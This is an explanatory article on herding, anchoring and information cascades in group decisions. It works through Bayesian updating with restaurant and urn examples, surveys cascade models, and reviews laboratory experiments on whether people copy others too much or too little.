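# Herding, anchoring and social influence in group decisions under uncertain information

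## What are herding, anchoring and social influence, and when is information uncertain?

In herding, anchoring and social influence, something other than a person's own evidence shapes a judgement or choice. People herd when they do something because others did it. Anchoring occurs when a person's estimate shifts towards a number they considered beforehand, whether or not that number is relevant. Social influence is the broadest term and covers any effect that other people have on what someone believes, says or does. Economists and psychologists study these effects mostly where good evidence is scarce, as when someone buys a share on a rumour.

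Charles Mackay wrote in 1841 that people go mad in herds and recover their senses slowly, one by one, and the word "herd" is still disparaging. Psychologists later studied the subject in the laboratory. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two motives for going along with others in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, and in 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave anchoring its standard definition in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Economists' formal models of many people learning from one another date mostly from the early 1990s, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021). Unlike Mackay's account, these models include the possibility that people who reason correctly from what they know can still copy one another into a mistake.

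So copying is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. To say whether someone copied too much or too little, we need a standard for how much a given piece of evidence should change a person's judgment.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar town must choose between two restaurants, A and B, and knows that one is better but has no idea which. A cousin who once ate there recommends A. Economists call this tip a private signal, meaning evidence that only one person has. The signal's precision is the probability that it is correct. If tips like the cousin's pick the better restaurant two times in three, their precision is 2/3.

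Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The cousin recommends A with probability 2/3 if A is better and 1/3 if A is worse, so the ratio is 2. The visitor began with even odds and should now hold odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 2/3. A second tip for A, from someone with separate experience and the same precision, doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5.

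A tip for B halves the odds that A is better, so one tip for each restaurant returns the odds to their starting value. When signals are equally precise, only the difference between the two tip counts matters. Five tips for A and three for B shift the odds as much as two for A and none for B. A signal of precision *p* has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 1.2 when *p* is 0.55 and 9 when *p* is 0.9.

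This gives "too much" and "too little" influence a definite meaning. If the cousin had recommended B and the visitor then met two strangers who each had their own tip for A, the odds for A would be 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, and the visitor should follow the strangers. Sticking with B would give the strangers' evidence too little weight, even if it looks like independence of mind, while feeling certain of A would give it too much.

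The multiplication works only if each tip is a separate piece of evidence. If both strangers got their tip from the same blog post, the second tip adds no evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the choice between A and B is again a coin toss. Counting them as two witnesses is an easy error to make, known as correlation neglect. *Judgment under Uncertainty* notes that people are more confident when their pieces of information agree, yet information agrees most often when it is redundant, and redundant information supports worse predictions than independent information of the same quality.

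### When nobody knows how good the evidence is

The visitor had the advantage of knowing that the precision was 2/3. People who use a weather service with a long public record are in a similar position. Its forecasts are noisy, meaning that they are sometimes wrong, but anyone can look up how often. People who receive an anonymous message about a failing bank, however, do not know how often such messages are true. A report is unverified information when its recipients do not know its precision.

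*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives an example from investment. A government publishes economic figures that every investor can see, but it may have doctored them. If officials would announce strong growth whatever had happened, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's beliefs. If they are honest, it may deserve a lot of weight. Each investor's opinion of the figures' quality is private, so investors can learn how much others trust the figures by watching how they react.

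Bayes' rule still applies when a source's precision is unknown, but a report should then change beliefs about the source as well as the claim. Suppose a source is equally likely to be careful, and right 90 per cent of the time, or worthless, and right half the time. Its average precision is 0.7, so a single report should multiply the odds of the claim by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, compared with 9 if the source were known to be careful. If the claim had only a 10 per cent chance of being true beforehand, a careful source would have reported it 18 per cent of the time and a worthless one 50 per cent of the time. The report should therefore lower the chance that the source is careful from one half to about one quarter, and raise the probability of the claim from 10 per cent to about 21 per cent.

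The starting assumption that the source is "equally likely" to be careful or worthless is a problem because, in practice, nobody supplies that figure. Two sensible people can choose different figures and reach very different conclusions. An observer can therefore say with some confidence that a response to a noisy signal is wrong, but has to be more cautious about judging a response to a rumour.

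### The terms, with examples

Bikhchandani and Sharma offer a practical test for *herding*. An investor herds if learning of other people's decisions changes her own. For example, she would have invested without knowing their decisions, but does not invest once she finds that others have stayed out, or the other way round. In a 1969 experiment by Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz, crowds herded when they joined the researchers' assistants in standing and staring up at nothing.

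*Spurious herding* looks like herding, but people act alike because each responds independently to the same public information. Pedestrians who open their umbrellas at the same moment are responding to the rain, and would do so even on an empty street. Bikhchandani and Sharma give the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive and leads many investors to sell at once.

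An *information cascade* is a situation in which a person's best action does not depend on their private signal. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term and illustrates how a cascade can form with the example of the paper's own submission to a journal. A referee who cannot judge quality perfectly should lean towards rejection after learning that another journal has rejected the paper, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further. If the earlier rejections would lead the next referee to reject the paper even after a favourable reading, that referee is in a cascade, and others can no longer infer the referee's own opinion from the verdict. Cascades could also affect donated kidneys, as there is evidence that patients on a waiting list refuse good kidneys because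 patients ahead of them refused.

Researchers use these words loosely. Abhijit Banerjee, who published a similar model in 1992, used "herding" for what others call a cascade, and Bikhchandani and colleagues warn in their review that economists give the word several meanings. They also distinguish a cascade, which concerns one person's reasoning, from the long run of identical choices that may follow it but can also occur without one.

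Psychologists also classify social influence by motive. Deutsch and Gerard describe *informational influence* as influence to accept what others supply "as evidence about reality". *Normative influence* is influence to conform to what others expect, in order to win approval or avoid ridicule. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives everyday examples of both. Passengers follow the crowd from an aeroplane because the crowd probably knows the way to the baggage carousel, and people buy shoes they cannot afford to win acceptance from a group they care about. Informational influence normally changes what a person believes, while normative influence may change only what the person says. Normative influence is the suspected cause when people repeat a group's obvious error in experiments such as those of the psychologist Solomon Asch.

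Normative and informational influence usually occur together. Deutsch and Gerard expected people who doubt their own judgement to be more open to both, and people who doubt others' judgement to be less open to informational influence. A hard question is therefore not by itself a reason to follow the crowd, since the crowd finds it hard too, though agreement among three uncertain judges may still be better evidence than the opinion of one. Deutsch and Gerard had no data on the prediction about doubting others, but it follows from Bayes' rule, under which the weight given to others' judgements depends on how precise their signals are relative to one's own.

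*Anchoring* can affect a person deciding alone. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. That value may come with the question, as when a buyer works down from the asking price of a used car, or from an unfinished calculation, as when a diner guesses the whole bill after adding up the first three dishes. Some movement towards an asking price is sensible, because the seller knows things about the car. A number from a roulette wheel gives no information about the car (its likelihood ratio is 1), so any movement towards it is an error.

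### One full restaurant, four causes

In the strange town, restaurant A is full, while restaurant B next door, with much the same menu, is nearly empty. Economists have studied this situation, which could have at least four causes.

The diners may share information. Perhaps every hotel in town hands out the same map with A marked on it, and nobody looked through the window. This is spurious herding. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, calls this kind of similarity a correlated effect, in which people in a group act alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar surroundings, without any social process.

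Or the diners may have known little when they arrived and inferred from the full tables that the food was good.

People may also follow a group to win approval. In a party of colleagues, one may privately prefer B but keep quiet because the manager likes A. Economists often divide this cause into two, the punishment of people who deviate and a simple preference for doing what others do. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, illustrate the first with dictatorships that jail dissidents and the second with people who wear Versace this season just because everyone else does.

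Finally, people may choose a restaurant because it is crowded. A busy room is livelier, and friends are more likely to be in it. Becker (1991), in *A Note on Restaurant Pricing and Other Examples of Social Influences*, assumed that each customer's demand rises with the demand of others, and used this to explain why popular restaurants don't raise their prices when people queue outside. In Karni and Levin's (1994) model, from *Social Attributes and Strategic Equilibrium*, popularity is part of a restaurant's attraction, so two neighbouring restaurants with similar menus can attract very different numbers of customers. A customer who values popularity could know for certain that B cooks better and still choose A. However, Manski lists restaurant dining among the activities that take more time the more people choose them.

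On a real evening all four are probably present, and the mixture determines how strongly the full tables suggest to the visitor on the pavement that A is better. If ten of the diners chose A on separate tips of precision 2/3, with no tips the other way, the odds that A is better are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten followed one map of the same precision, the odds are 2 to 1. If most of them followed the first two or three diners, the evidence is little more than what those two or three knew. Diners who came for the company give almost no evidence about the food.

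The causes also call for different responses. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider spurious herding efficient and in need of no remedy. Inferring information from others' choices can go badly wrong even when each step is reasonable. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors, of whom 20 think a foreign market is worth entering and 80 do not. If the investors pooled their views, all 100 would stay out. But if the first few to decide are among the 20, some of the pessimists may change their minds on seeing them invest, and most of the 100 may enter the market. Publishing the investors' private assessments would help in that case, but it would not help colleagues who are afraid of the manager.

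Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that the cause of conformity also affects how durable it is. Conformity that rests on punishment, a taste for conforming or the gains from joining others tends to be rigid, and becomes more so as more people join. A cascade rests on very little information, so a little more can overturn it. On this view, one bad hygiene report would empty a restaurant whose customers had inferred its quality from each other, but would do less harm to one that people chose because their friends go there. This contrast is probably too sharp. Customers in Becker's model care directly about the size of the crowd, yet their demand is also fickle, and it is much easier to go out of fashion than to come into it. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence of an earlier cascade.

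In the restaurant example, each cause could be tested separately. Frosting the windows would stop people from drawing inferences from full tables, while the people with maps would keep coming. Letting people dine unseen should make the wish for approval much less influential. Researchers who have only a record of what people chose cannot run these tests, and Manski judges that such records have limited power to distinguish one process from another, or from people acting entirely on their own. The New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) makes the same criticism of earlier finance studies, which treated clusters of similar trades as herding, although a public announcement can produce the same clusters. Manski recommended running controlled experiments and asking people directly how they perceive the interactions they take part in.

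## When is it rational to ignore one's own information and copy others?

The visitor who finds restaurant A full has to guess how many of the diners chose it on their own evidence. Two papers from 1992 model what happens when people choose in turn and everyone makes that guess correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch gave cascades their name, and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* independently reached much the same conclusion. In both models, each person sees the earlier choices but not the private signals behind them. People have no desire to fit in, and the size of the crowd doesn't affect how good their meal is, so any copying comes from inference alone.

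### The first three people in the queue

In their later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues use a simplified version of the 1992 model. One of two restaurants is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one at the outset. Each person has one independent private signal of the same precision *p*, which is above one half. People go to the restaurant they think is more likely to be better, and follow their own signal if they find the two equally likely. Everyone knows all of this about everyone else.

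If *p* = 2/3, each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ann is at the front and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Suppose she goes to A. Bob infers that her signal favoured A. If his own signal also favours A, the odds for A are 4 to 1 and he goes in after her. If it favours B, the two signals cancel, the odds are even, and he follows his own signal to B. His choice therefore reveals his signal, as Ann's did.

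Carol comes third. If Ann and Bob went different ways, their signals cancel and she is in the position Ann was in. If both went to A, she can infer two signals for A, which make the odds 4 to 1 in favor of A. Her own signal raises those odds to 8 to 1 if it is for A and lowers them to 2 to 1 if it is for B. She therefore goes to A whatever her signal, so she is in a cascade. Copying is the right decision because, even with a signal for B, she will be right two times in three if she copies Ann and Bob and one time in three if she follows her own signal.

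Dan, who is fourth, can work out that Carol would have gone to A whatever her own signal. Her choice therefore gives him no information, the odds he faces are still 4 to 1, and he copies too, as does everyone behind him. A thousand people at A then provide only as much evidence as two signals. A passer-by who treated each diner's choice as independent evidence would be committing correlation neglect.

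When everyone's signals are equally precise, it is rational to ignore one's own once the signals inferred from others' choices favour one option by two. Someone with a more precise signal should require a larger lead before copying. A latecomer whose signal favours B with a precision of 0.9, and so a likelihood ratio of 9, should choose B even though a thousand people have chosen A.

### How often the queue is wrong

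To find how often a cascade settles on the better restaurant, take the people in pairs from the front. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability *p*², and both have wrong ones with probability (1 − *p*)². Either way they make the same choice and a cascade begins. Otherwise they split, the evidence returns to even, and the next pair starts afresh. Splits only postpone the outcome, so what matters is how often a matching pair is a correct pair:

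probability of a correct cascade = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For *p* = 2/3 this is (4/9) / (5/9), or 0.8, matching the 4 to 1 odds that Carol faced. One queue in five ends up at the worse restaurant and stays there.

The same pairs show how much evidence the queue uses. Each pair matches with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so on average it takes one divided by that number of pairs to get a match, and twice as many people:

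average number of people who act on their own signal = 2 / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For *p* = 2/3 the answer is 3.6. Everyone else's signal goes to waste.

A group whose members could see one another's signals would do far better. The table compares a cascade with the majority verdict of 21 pooled signals.

| Precision of each signal | Chance that the cascade is correct | Average number who use their own signal | Chance that the majority of 21 pooled signals is correct |
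|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 60% | 3.96 | 68% |
| 2/3 | 80% | 3.6 | 94% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 3.2 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 2.4 | over 99.99% |

With more signals, the pooled group approaches certainty, while the queue's accuracy stops rising once a cascade starts. The first four people are as accurate seeing earlier choices as they would be seeing earlier signals. With *p* = 2/3, the third and fourth are each right 74 per cent of the time in either case. The fifth is right 77 per cent of the time, but would be right 79 per cent of the time if they saw the signals. The gap widens after that.

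Which restaurant people choose depends on the order in which the signals arrive. Everybody ends up at A if the first four signals are A, A, B, B, but at B if the same four arrive as B, B, A, A.

Everyone in the queue chooses sensibly given what they know, but Carol chooses for her own benefit, and the people behind her would have learned more if she had followed her signal. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality, an externality being an effect on people who have no say in the decision. A choice can affect later people even when the chooser is indifferent. In the original paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues had an indifferent person toss a coin. Bob is as well off tossing a coin as following his signal, but the coin toss makes his choice less informative, and the chance of a correct cascade at *p* = 2/3 falls from 80 per cent to 71 per cent (5/7).

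A crowd can therefore gain when some of its members choose without seeing what others chose. Suppose the first ten people choose independently and everyone after them sees all ten choices. With *p* = 2/3, the chance that the crowd settles on the better restaurant rises from 80 to about 90 per cent. The ten themselves lose out, since each is right only two times in three. Overconfidence has the same effect when it leads early arrivals to trust their own signals too much. In a model by Bernardo and Welch (2001), cited in the review, a few overconfident entrepreneurs improve everyone else's later decisions.

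### Banerjee's search for one right answer

Banerjee also introduces his argument with restaurants. Everyone starts with a slight leaning, 51 to 49, towards restaurant A. Of 100 people, 99 have signals for B, but the one with a signal for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so she follows the initial leaning and goes to A too. Everyone else does the same, even though the combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. A single choice starts the cascade here because the initial leaning breaks the tie that Bob faced.

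In his formal model, the options are points along a line, and only one of them pays anything. Each person has a signal with probability α. The signal identifies the right point with probability β and otherwise a random one. People without a signal copy someone who seems to have one.

Suppose the first two people choose the same spot and the third has a signal for a different one. The first person must have had a signal, which was as likely to be right as the third person's. The second person either had no signal and copied the first, or had a signal for the same spot, and two signals can agree only if they are right. The second choice adds some support for that spot, so the third person should abandon her own signal and join them. A person can be sure of being right only if her signal matches a spot that someone else has already chosen.

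The probability that nobody ever finds the right spot, however many people search, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

In Banerjee's herding model, if half the people have signals and half the signals are right, the chance that nobody in a large crowd finds the right spot is one third. If people searched without watching each other, about a quarter would find it. When the first finder earns a bigger reward than the rest, as in academic research, people with signals hold out longer before joining a crowd. If the difference in reward is small, they join as soon as they did before.

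### Why a little news can end a cascade

A cascade is easy to disturb because it rests on a lead of only two signals. Suppose a thousand people have gone to A, and a critic then publishes a verdict for B that everyone reads and that has the same precision as a private signal, 2/3. The odds for A drop from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. If the next person has a signal for B, the odds are even and she goes to B. Her choice depends on her signal again, so the cascade is over. The length of the queue makes no difference, because the lead came from the matching pair that started the cascade, and nobody who joined later added any evidence.

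A contrary report may not change the crowd's direction. If the next person's signal favours A, she chooses A, the odds return to 4 to 1 and the cascade resumes. If A is actually worse, the next person has a two in three chance of receiving a signal for B. Once she acts on that signal, the odds are even again and the queue has an 80 per cent chance of settling on B. One contrary report therefore corrects a mistaken crowd a little more than half the time (8 times in 15). If the crowd was right, the report permanently misleads it only 1 time in 15.

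If indifferent people follow their own signals, one critic with a precision of only 0.6 would have no effect, but two would. In the 1992 version, where indifferent people toss a coin, a single report slightly weaker than a private signal is enough to have an effect, because onlookers cannot be sure that the second person had a signal for A. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, in this version with signals of precision 0.75, the chance of a correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81 per cent without public reports, 86 per cent with an average of one report per thousand people, and 98 per cent with an average of ten.

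Public information can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose a public report, slightly more precise than anyone's private signal, comes out before Ann chooses. Ann should follow it even against her own signal, and so should everybody else. Everyone then relies on one report that is right about two times in three, whereas without it the crowd would have been right four times in five. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that sketchy early reports about the benefits of oat bran may have done more harm than good in this way. Once a cascade has begun, people learn nothing from each other's choices anyway, so further public information can only help those still to choose.

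### When choices reveal more

A choice between two restaurants reveals little about a person's beliefs. Carol goes to A whether she thinks it is 67 or 89 per cent likely to be better, so others can't infer her signal from her choice. Suppose instead that each person had to state the probability that A is better, and lost money in proportion to the square of the error. Each person would then do best to state their true belief. Carol would say 67 or 89 per cent depending on her signal, Dan could infer the signal from her answer, and no cascade would start. The crowd would eventually become almost certain of the truth.

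A fine scale of choices does not prevent herding if it stops short of certainty. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a case in which people name the probability that restaurant A is better than B but cannot go above 3/4. If each signal is correct with probability 2/3, a lead of three signals for A makes everyone name 3/4 whatever their own signal, and learning stops. If B is in fact better, this has a 1 in 8 chance of happening. The crowd never gets stuck on B because the scale has no such limit at the bottom.

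A cascade is prevented when people's choices respond to small changes in their beliefs. Banerjee's searchers can choose any point on a line, but a near miss earns nothing, so a small change in belief gives them no reason to move slightly. In practice, people often can't make small adjustments. Banerjee notes that machines come in only a few sizes, and the review cites evidence that investors tend to place orders in round numbers. Adding more options usually helps, but an attractive compromise can make matters worse if people settle on it early instead of using their signals.

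### When some signals are very strong

In the basic model every signal has the same strength. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, allowed signals to vary in strength. With two possible truths and a finite number of actions, they found that the crowd is sure to end up right if and only if signals are unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how strongly a signal can favor either truth over the other.

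Bikhchandani and colleagues give two examples in which the signal is a number *s* between 0 and 1 and a high number favours A. If the likelihood ratio is (½ + *s*)/(3/2 − *s*), it stays between 1/3 and 3. Once the evidence from earlier choices puts the odds for A above 3 to 1, no signal can justify going to B. If the ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*), it can take any positive value, so however long people have been going to the wrong restaurant, someone will eventually have a signal strong enough to justify switching.

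When one person leaves a very long queue for A and chooses B, she can undo the evidence of the whole queue. Onlookers know that only a very strong signal could have justified her choice, and if they share her tastes they should now think B at least as good as A. The people in such a queue are not in a cascade, since each would have left if their signal had been strong enough, but they can still all make the same choice from some point on.

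The theorem applies to an infinitely long queue, so it guarantees little about a queue of two hundred people. If very strong signals are rare, it may take a very long time for one to appear, and in some cases the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite. No one can tell from data whether extremely strong signals are very rare or do not exist.

These results also depend partly on the assumptions that everyone wants the same thing and knows how precise other people's signals are. Smith and Sørensen showed that when tastes differ, the crowd can reach a state they call confounded learning, in which past choices no longer help anyone decide and people of each type keep splitting between the two options forever. The review describes a model in which people do not know how precise others' signals are, which is closer to the position of someone who hears a rumour, and guard against the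 worst case. Someone thinking of leaving a queue then fears that the people in it are very well informed, while joining it risks only the loss of one's own noisy signal, so a cascade can persist even when signals are unbounded.

### When people see results, or can wait

Diners in these models never learn how anyone's meal turned out. If they did, they would soon abandon a bad restaurant, but they might never learn whether an untried one is better. In an example from the review, option *a* pays either 1 or −1, option *b* pays either 2 or −2, and everyone sees the payoff of any option that someone has chosen. Early signals favour *a*, someone tries it, and it pays 1. From then on, *b* is worth trying only for a person who thinks it more than 75 per cent likely to pay 2, so a single favourable signal of precision 2/3 is not enough. Everybody then chooses *a*, and nobody finds out if *b* would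 have paid 2. More accurate reviews of the popular option can make this outcome more likely.

The farming cases that Bikhchandani and colleagues offered as possible cascades have a similar complication. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers using a hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later. The new seed yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. Their experience of eating the corn is a simpler explanation for the reversal, though it may also have been a mistaken cascade that corrected itself.

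The other simplifying assumption of the basic model is that people arrive in a fixed order. In practice, people can often wait to see what others do, and those with the weakest signals have the most to gain from waiting. If everyone knows whose signal is the most precise, that person goes first and all the others follow at once. If the leader's precision is 0.75, the crowd is right 75 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 80 per cent that a queue in fixed order would achieve if everyone's precision were 2/3.

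The review describes a model by Zhang (1997) in which people know how precise their own information is but not how precise anyone else's is. Everyone waits, and those with less precise information are prepared to wait longer. The best-informed person acts first, and everyone else immediately does the same. From outside, this would look like a long calm followed by a sudden rush, and the rush would rest on one person's signal. Knowing less can even be an advantage, because it pushes others to move first.

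In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue that two objections need not rule out herds if investors can also choose when to invest. The first is that herds should disappear when investors can vary how much they invest, as the probability-naming example suggests. The second is that market prices move and so give traders information that diners lack.

### More than two possibilities

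In the basic model, either A or B is better. With two possible truths and a finite set of actions, the initial odds do not affect whether a crowd is at risk of settling on the wrong action, as long as both truths start with a nonzero probability. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, proved that the initial odds can affect this when there are three possible truths.

Chen's example, which has two actions, can be illustrated by villagers deciding whether to stop drinking from a well whose water may be too acidic, fine or too alkaline. Stopping is right unless the water is fine. Each villager has a private test reading, which can be arbitrarily strong evidence for any one condition over any other. But no reading can be arbitrarily strong evidence that the water is fine rather than at one of the two extremes, because alkaline water could easily produce any reading that is strong evidence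 against acidic water. Once each extreme is at least as probable as fine water, a villager should stop drinking whatever her reading.

Suppose the villagers initially think the water has a 3/14 chance of being acid, a 3/14 chance of being alkaline, and an 8/14 chance of being fine. They might then all stop drinking, one after another. Each person who stops makes both extremes look more probable, and beliefs drift towards one third for each condition, where readings no longer matter. If the water is fine, the village has permanently abandoned a good well.

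If the starting beliefs are instead 4/14 for acid, 7/14 for fine and 3/14 for alkaline, a run of people who stop drinking first makes acid more probable than fine. After that, the only readings that would lead someone to carry on drinking are ones that do not distinguish alkaline from fine, so each further person who stops raises the odds of acid against fine and leaves the odds of alkaline against fine unchanged. Beliefs move towards certainty of acid and away from the trap, and if the water is not acid, somebody's reading will eventually break the run. The village ends up with the right action. The same is true of almost every starting belief outside the region where readings are already useless. The exceptions are starting beliefs from which some run of choices leads to an exact balance between acid and alkaline.

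A small change to the probabilities of the readings in one direction leaves this escape intact, but a small change in the other direction makes a wrong herd possible from every starting belief that rules nothing out.

Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* that with more than two possibilities, learning depends on people's preferences as well as the quality of their signals. Chen's condition, escapability, requires that private signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence against each action people might take. If it fails, a wrong herd is possible from at least some starting beliefs. When the possibilities have a natural order, each action is best over an unbroken range of them, and higher signals consistently point to higher values, meeting the condition is also enough to rule out a wrong herd from any starting belief.

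Whether people herd on the wrong choice can depend on which actions are available to them. Suppose a share may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued, and each investor's signal is the truth plus normally distributed noise. Buying is profitable if the share is undervalued, because the price will recover, and if it is overvalued, because a buyer can ride the bubble. Staying out is best if the share is fairly valued. If investors can only buy or stay out, a wrong herd is possible from any starting belief that gives all three cases some probability. If they can also sell a small amount, which is best when the share is overvalued, they are sure to end up making the right choice. This is because investors with very high signals now sell instead of buying, so others can tell an overvalued share from an undervalued one. Wrong herds become possible again if the noise follows a skewed distribution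 in which high signals are never very strong evidence.

Chen's result also implies that public news can do more than break a single cascade. With two possibilities, a report that rules out neither may break one cascade, but the crowd can still fall into a wrong one later. In the well example, one report could move the villagers from a belief at which their own readings don't affect their choices to one from which they almost certainly find the right answer.

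## Do people in experiments copy others too much or too little?

The cascade model gives an exact prediction of what Carol should do once Ann and Bob have both chosen A, so experimenters can test whether real people do it. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, replaced the restaurants with two urns. They picked one urn at random and did not reveal which. In the baseline version, two thirds of the balls in each urn were that urn's colour, so a single draw had a precision of 2/3. Participants drew a ball in private, put it back, and announced in turn which urn they thought was in use. They earned money for a correct prediction, whatever the others had said, so the payment did not reward matching the group in itself.

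Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most rounds in which the early announcements justified one. Even if everyone reasoned perfectly, the group would settle on the wrong urn one time in five with draws this precise, so people who announced the wrong urn after drawing a ball that favoured the right one were not necessarily reasoning badly. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and again observed substantial cascades, including in a version that rewarded people for agreeing with each other.

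A run of identical announcements need not be a cascade. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) therefore also asked participants to state their beliefs and used signals of varying strength.

Runs of identical guesses in the laboratory also break more often than they should. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had seven people guess in turn between two colours. Each person saw a ball that matched the correct colour with probability 2/3, and the initial odds were 55 to 45 in favour of blue. If everyone had reasoned perfectly, all seven would have made the same guess in 75 per cent of the 162 sequences. They did so in only 37 per cent, because people relied too much on their own ball.

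### How strong must the evidence be before people copy?

Broken runs are only a rough measure of how well people copy. If Ann and Bob sometimes make mistakes, their choices are weaker evidence than the model assumes, and Carol may be right to trust her own ball. To say that she copies too little, we need to know how often copying ordinary participants leads to the right choice.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments to measure how often a participant's private signal was wrong, given that signal and the earlier choices they had seen. For example, if participants who had seen two choices of A and drawn a ball for B were facing urn A in 65 of 100 cases, ignoring the ball would have been right 65 per cent of the time. A person who judged the evidence correctly would copy the crowd whenever their own signal was more likely wrong than right. The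 average participant did so only when the probability that it was wrong exceeded about 0.68, or odds of roughly 2 to 1. When copying was the better choice, participants copied just 44 per cent of the time and lost a substantial part of their possible earnings.

Carol is close to this threshold, since the odds that her contrary ball is wrong are 2 to 1 if Ann and Bob each followed their own. By Weizsäcker's estimate, an average participant in her place would be about as likely to follow the ball as to follow Ann and Bob.

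Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should*, repeated Weizsäcker's analysis with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. About 95 per cent of the data were the same. They confirmed that people favour their own signal, but found a much weaker bias than Weizsäcker had. The average participant switched to copying when the probability that copying was right reached 0.61, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When copying was the better choice, participants copied 60 per cent of the time and earned 87 per cent of what they could have. When following their own signal was better, they did so 92 per cent of the time and earned 93 per cent of what they could have. Many of the failures to copy therefore happened when copying would have gained little.

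### Why the two analyses disagree

Weizsäcker's method counts how often each signal was wrong in the rounds that were played, so chance affects the result. Suppose that in some situation a participant's own ball is wrong with probability 0.4, so everybody should follow it, and that the situation came up ten times. In about one such case in six, the ball will be wrong six or more times by chance. The method would then imply that copying was right at least 60 per cent of the time, and would count participants who sensibly followed their own ball as wrong not to copy.

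Ziegelmeyer and colleagues removed this source of error by using the initial odds and the precision of the balls. The experimenters had announced both to the participants, so only other people's behaviour was unknown. In their reanalysis, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues estimated how often people with each kind of ball made each choice at each step of the queue, then combined those rates with the true odds and precision using Bayes' rule.

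To show that the difference matters, they calculated how hypothetical ideal players would look under both methods. These players understand the situation perfectly, including how often others make mistakes, but make random mistakes themselves, mostly when little is at stake. They should switch at 0.5, but under Weizsäcker's method they appeared to switch at 0.56 if they made mistakes rarely and at 0.66 if they made them often. The method could therefore find a bias in people who had none. In four of the experimental treatments, it even implied that the first person in the queue, who has nobody to copy, would do better by betting against their own ball.

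Weizsäcker had tried to correct for sampling error, partly by splitting the data into two halves and using one to correct the other. The paper's web appendix also repeats the analysis on situations that came up often, and for those with more than 100 observations the fitted line still gives a switching point of about 0.66. But this restriction leaves only the few experiments that repeated the same situation many times. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer found hardly any bias towards people's own signals. The bias probably exists but varies a lot between experiments, and 2 to 1 looks too high as a general estimate.

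The two analyses also differ on unanimous crowds. Weizsäcker concluded that people learn better from others when the earlier choices all agree, even after accounting for how much copying pays. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found no such advantage after correcting the payoffs. In their view, a unanimous run is no easier to interpret, but people do better after one because it is more valuable evidence.

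Some of the remaining reluctance to copy may be generosity. In March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, later participants could see the guesses of one group (the observed) but not those of another (the unobserved). Both groups saw the same earlier guesses. In the part where both had balls of precision 2/3, the unobserved copied 76 per cent of the time when copying paid, and the observed 55 per cent. When copying paid only slightly, the gap was wider, at 73 against 45 per cent. March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that the observed followed their own ball largely because they knew it would inform the people behind them. If so, they were partly correcting what Banerjee called the herd externality, at a small cost to themselves. Following their own ball counts as an error if we consider only each person's own earnings. Generosity can't explain everything, because the unobserved also departed from the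 ideal pattern, though by less.

### Strong signals and long queues

Most cascade experiments give everyone equally good signals, and once a cascade has begun, copying is the right choice for everyone. These experiments can easily detect people who copy too little but hardly ever people who copy too much. March and Ziegelmeyer therefore varied the precision of the signals, which were drawn balls, for participants whose choices no other participant saw. The people these participants observed always drew balls of precision 2/3.

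The number of correctly coloured balls out of 21 was 12, 14 or 18, giving likelihood ratios of 4/3, 2 and 6. The public guesses never provided more than about two signals' worth of evidence, however many people agreed, so they could multiply the odds by about 4 at most. Someone whose ball came from the urn with 18 should therefore always have followed their own ball. The table gives the percentage of unobserved participants who went against their own ball, combining blue and orange balls.

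| Lead of public guesses against the person's own ball | Precision 0.57 | Precision 0.67 | Precision 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 30% | under 5% |
| 2 | 82% | 72% | 19% |
| 4 | 91% | 89% | 49% |
| 5 or more | over 90% | over 90% | 53% |
| Leads at which copying paid | 1 or more | 2 or more, and about break-even at 1 | none |

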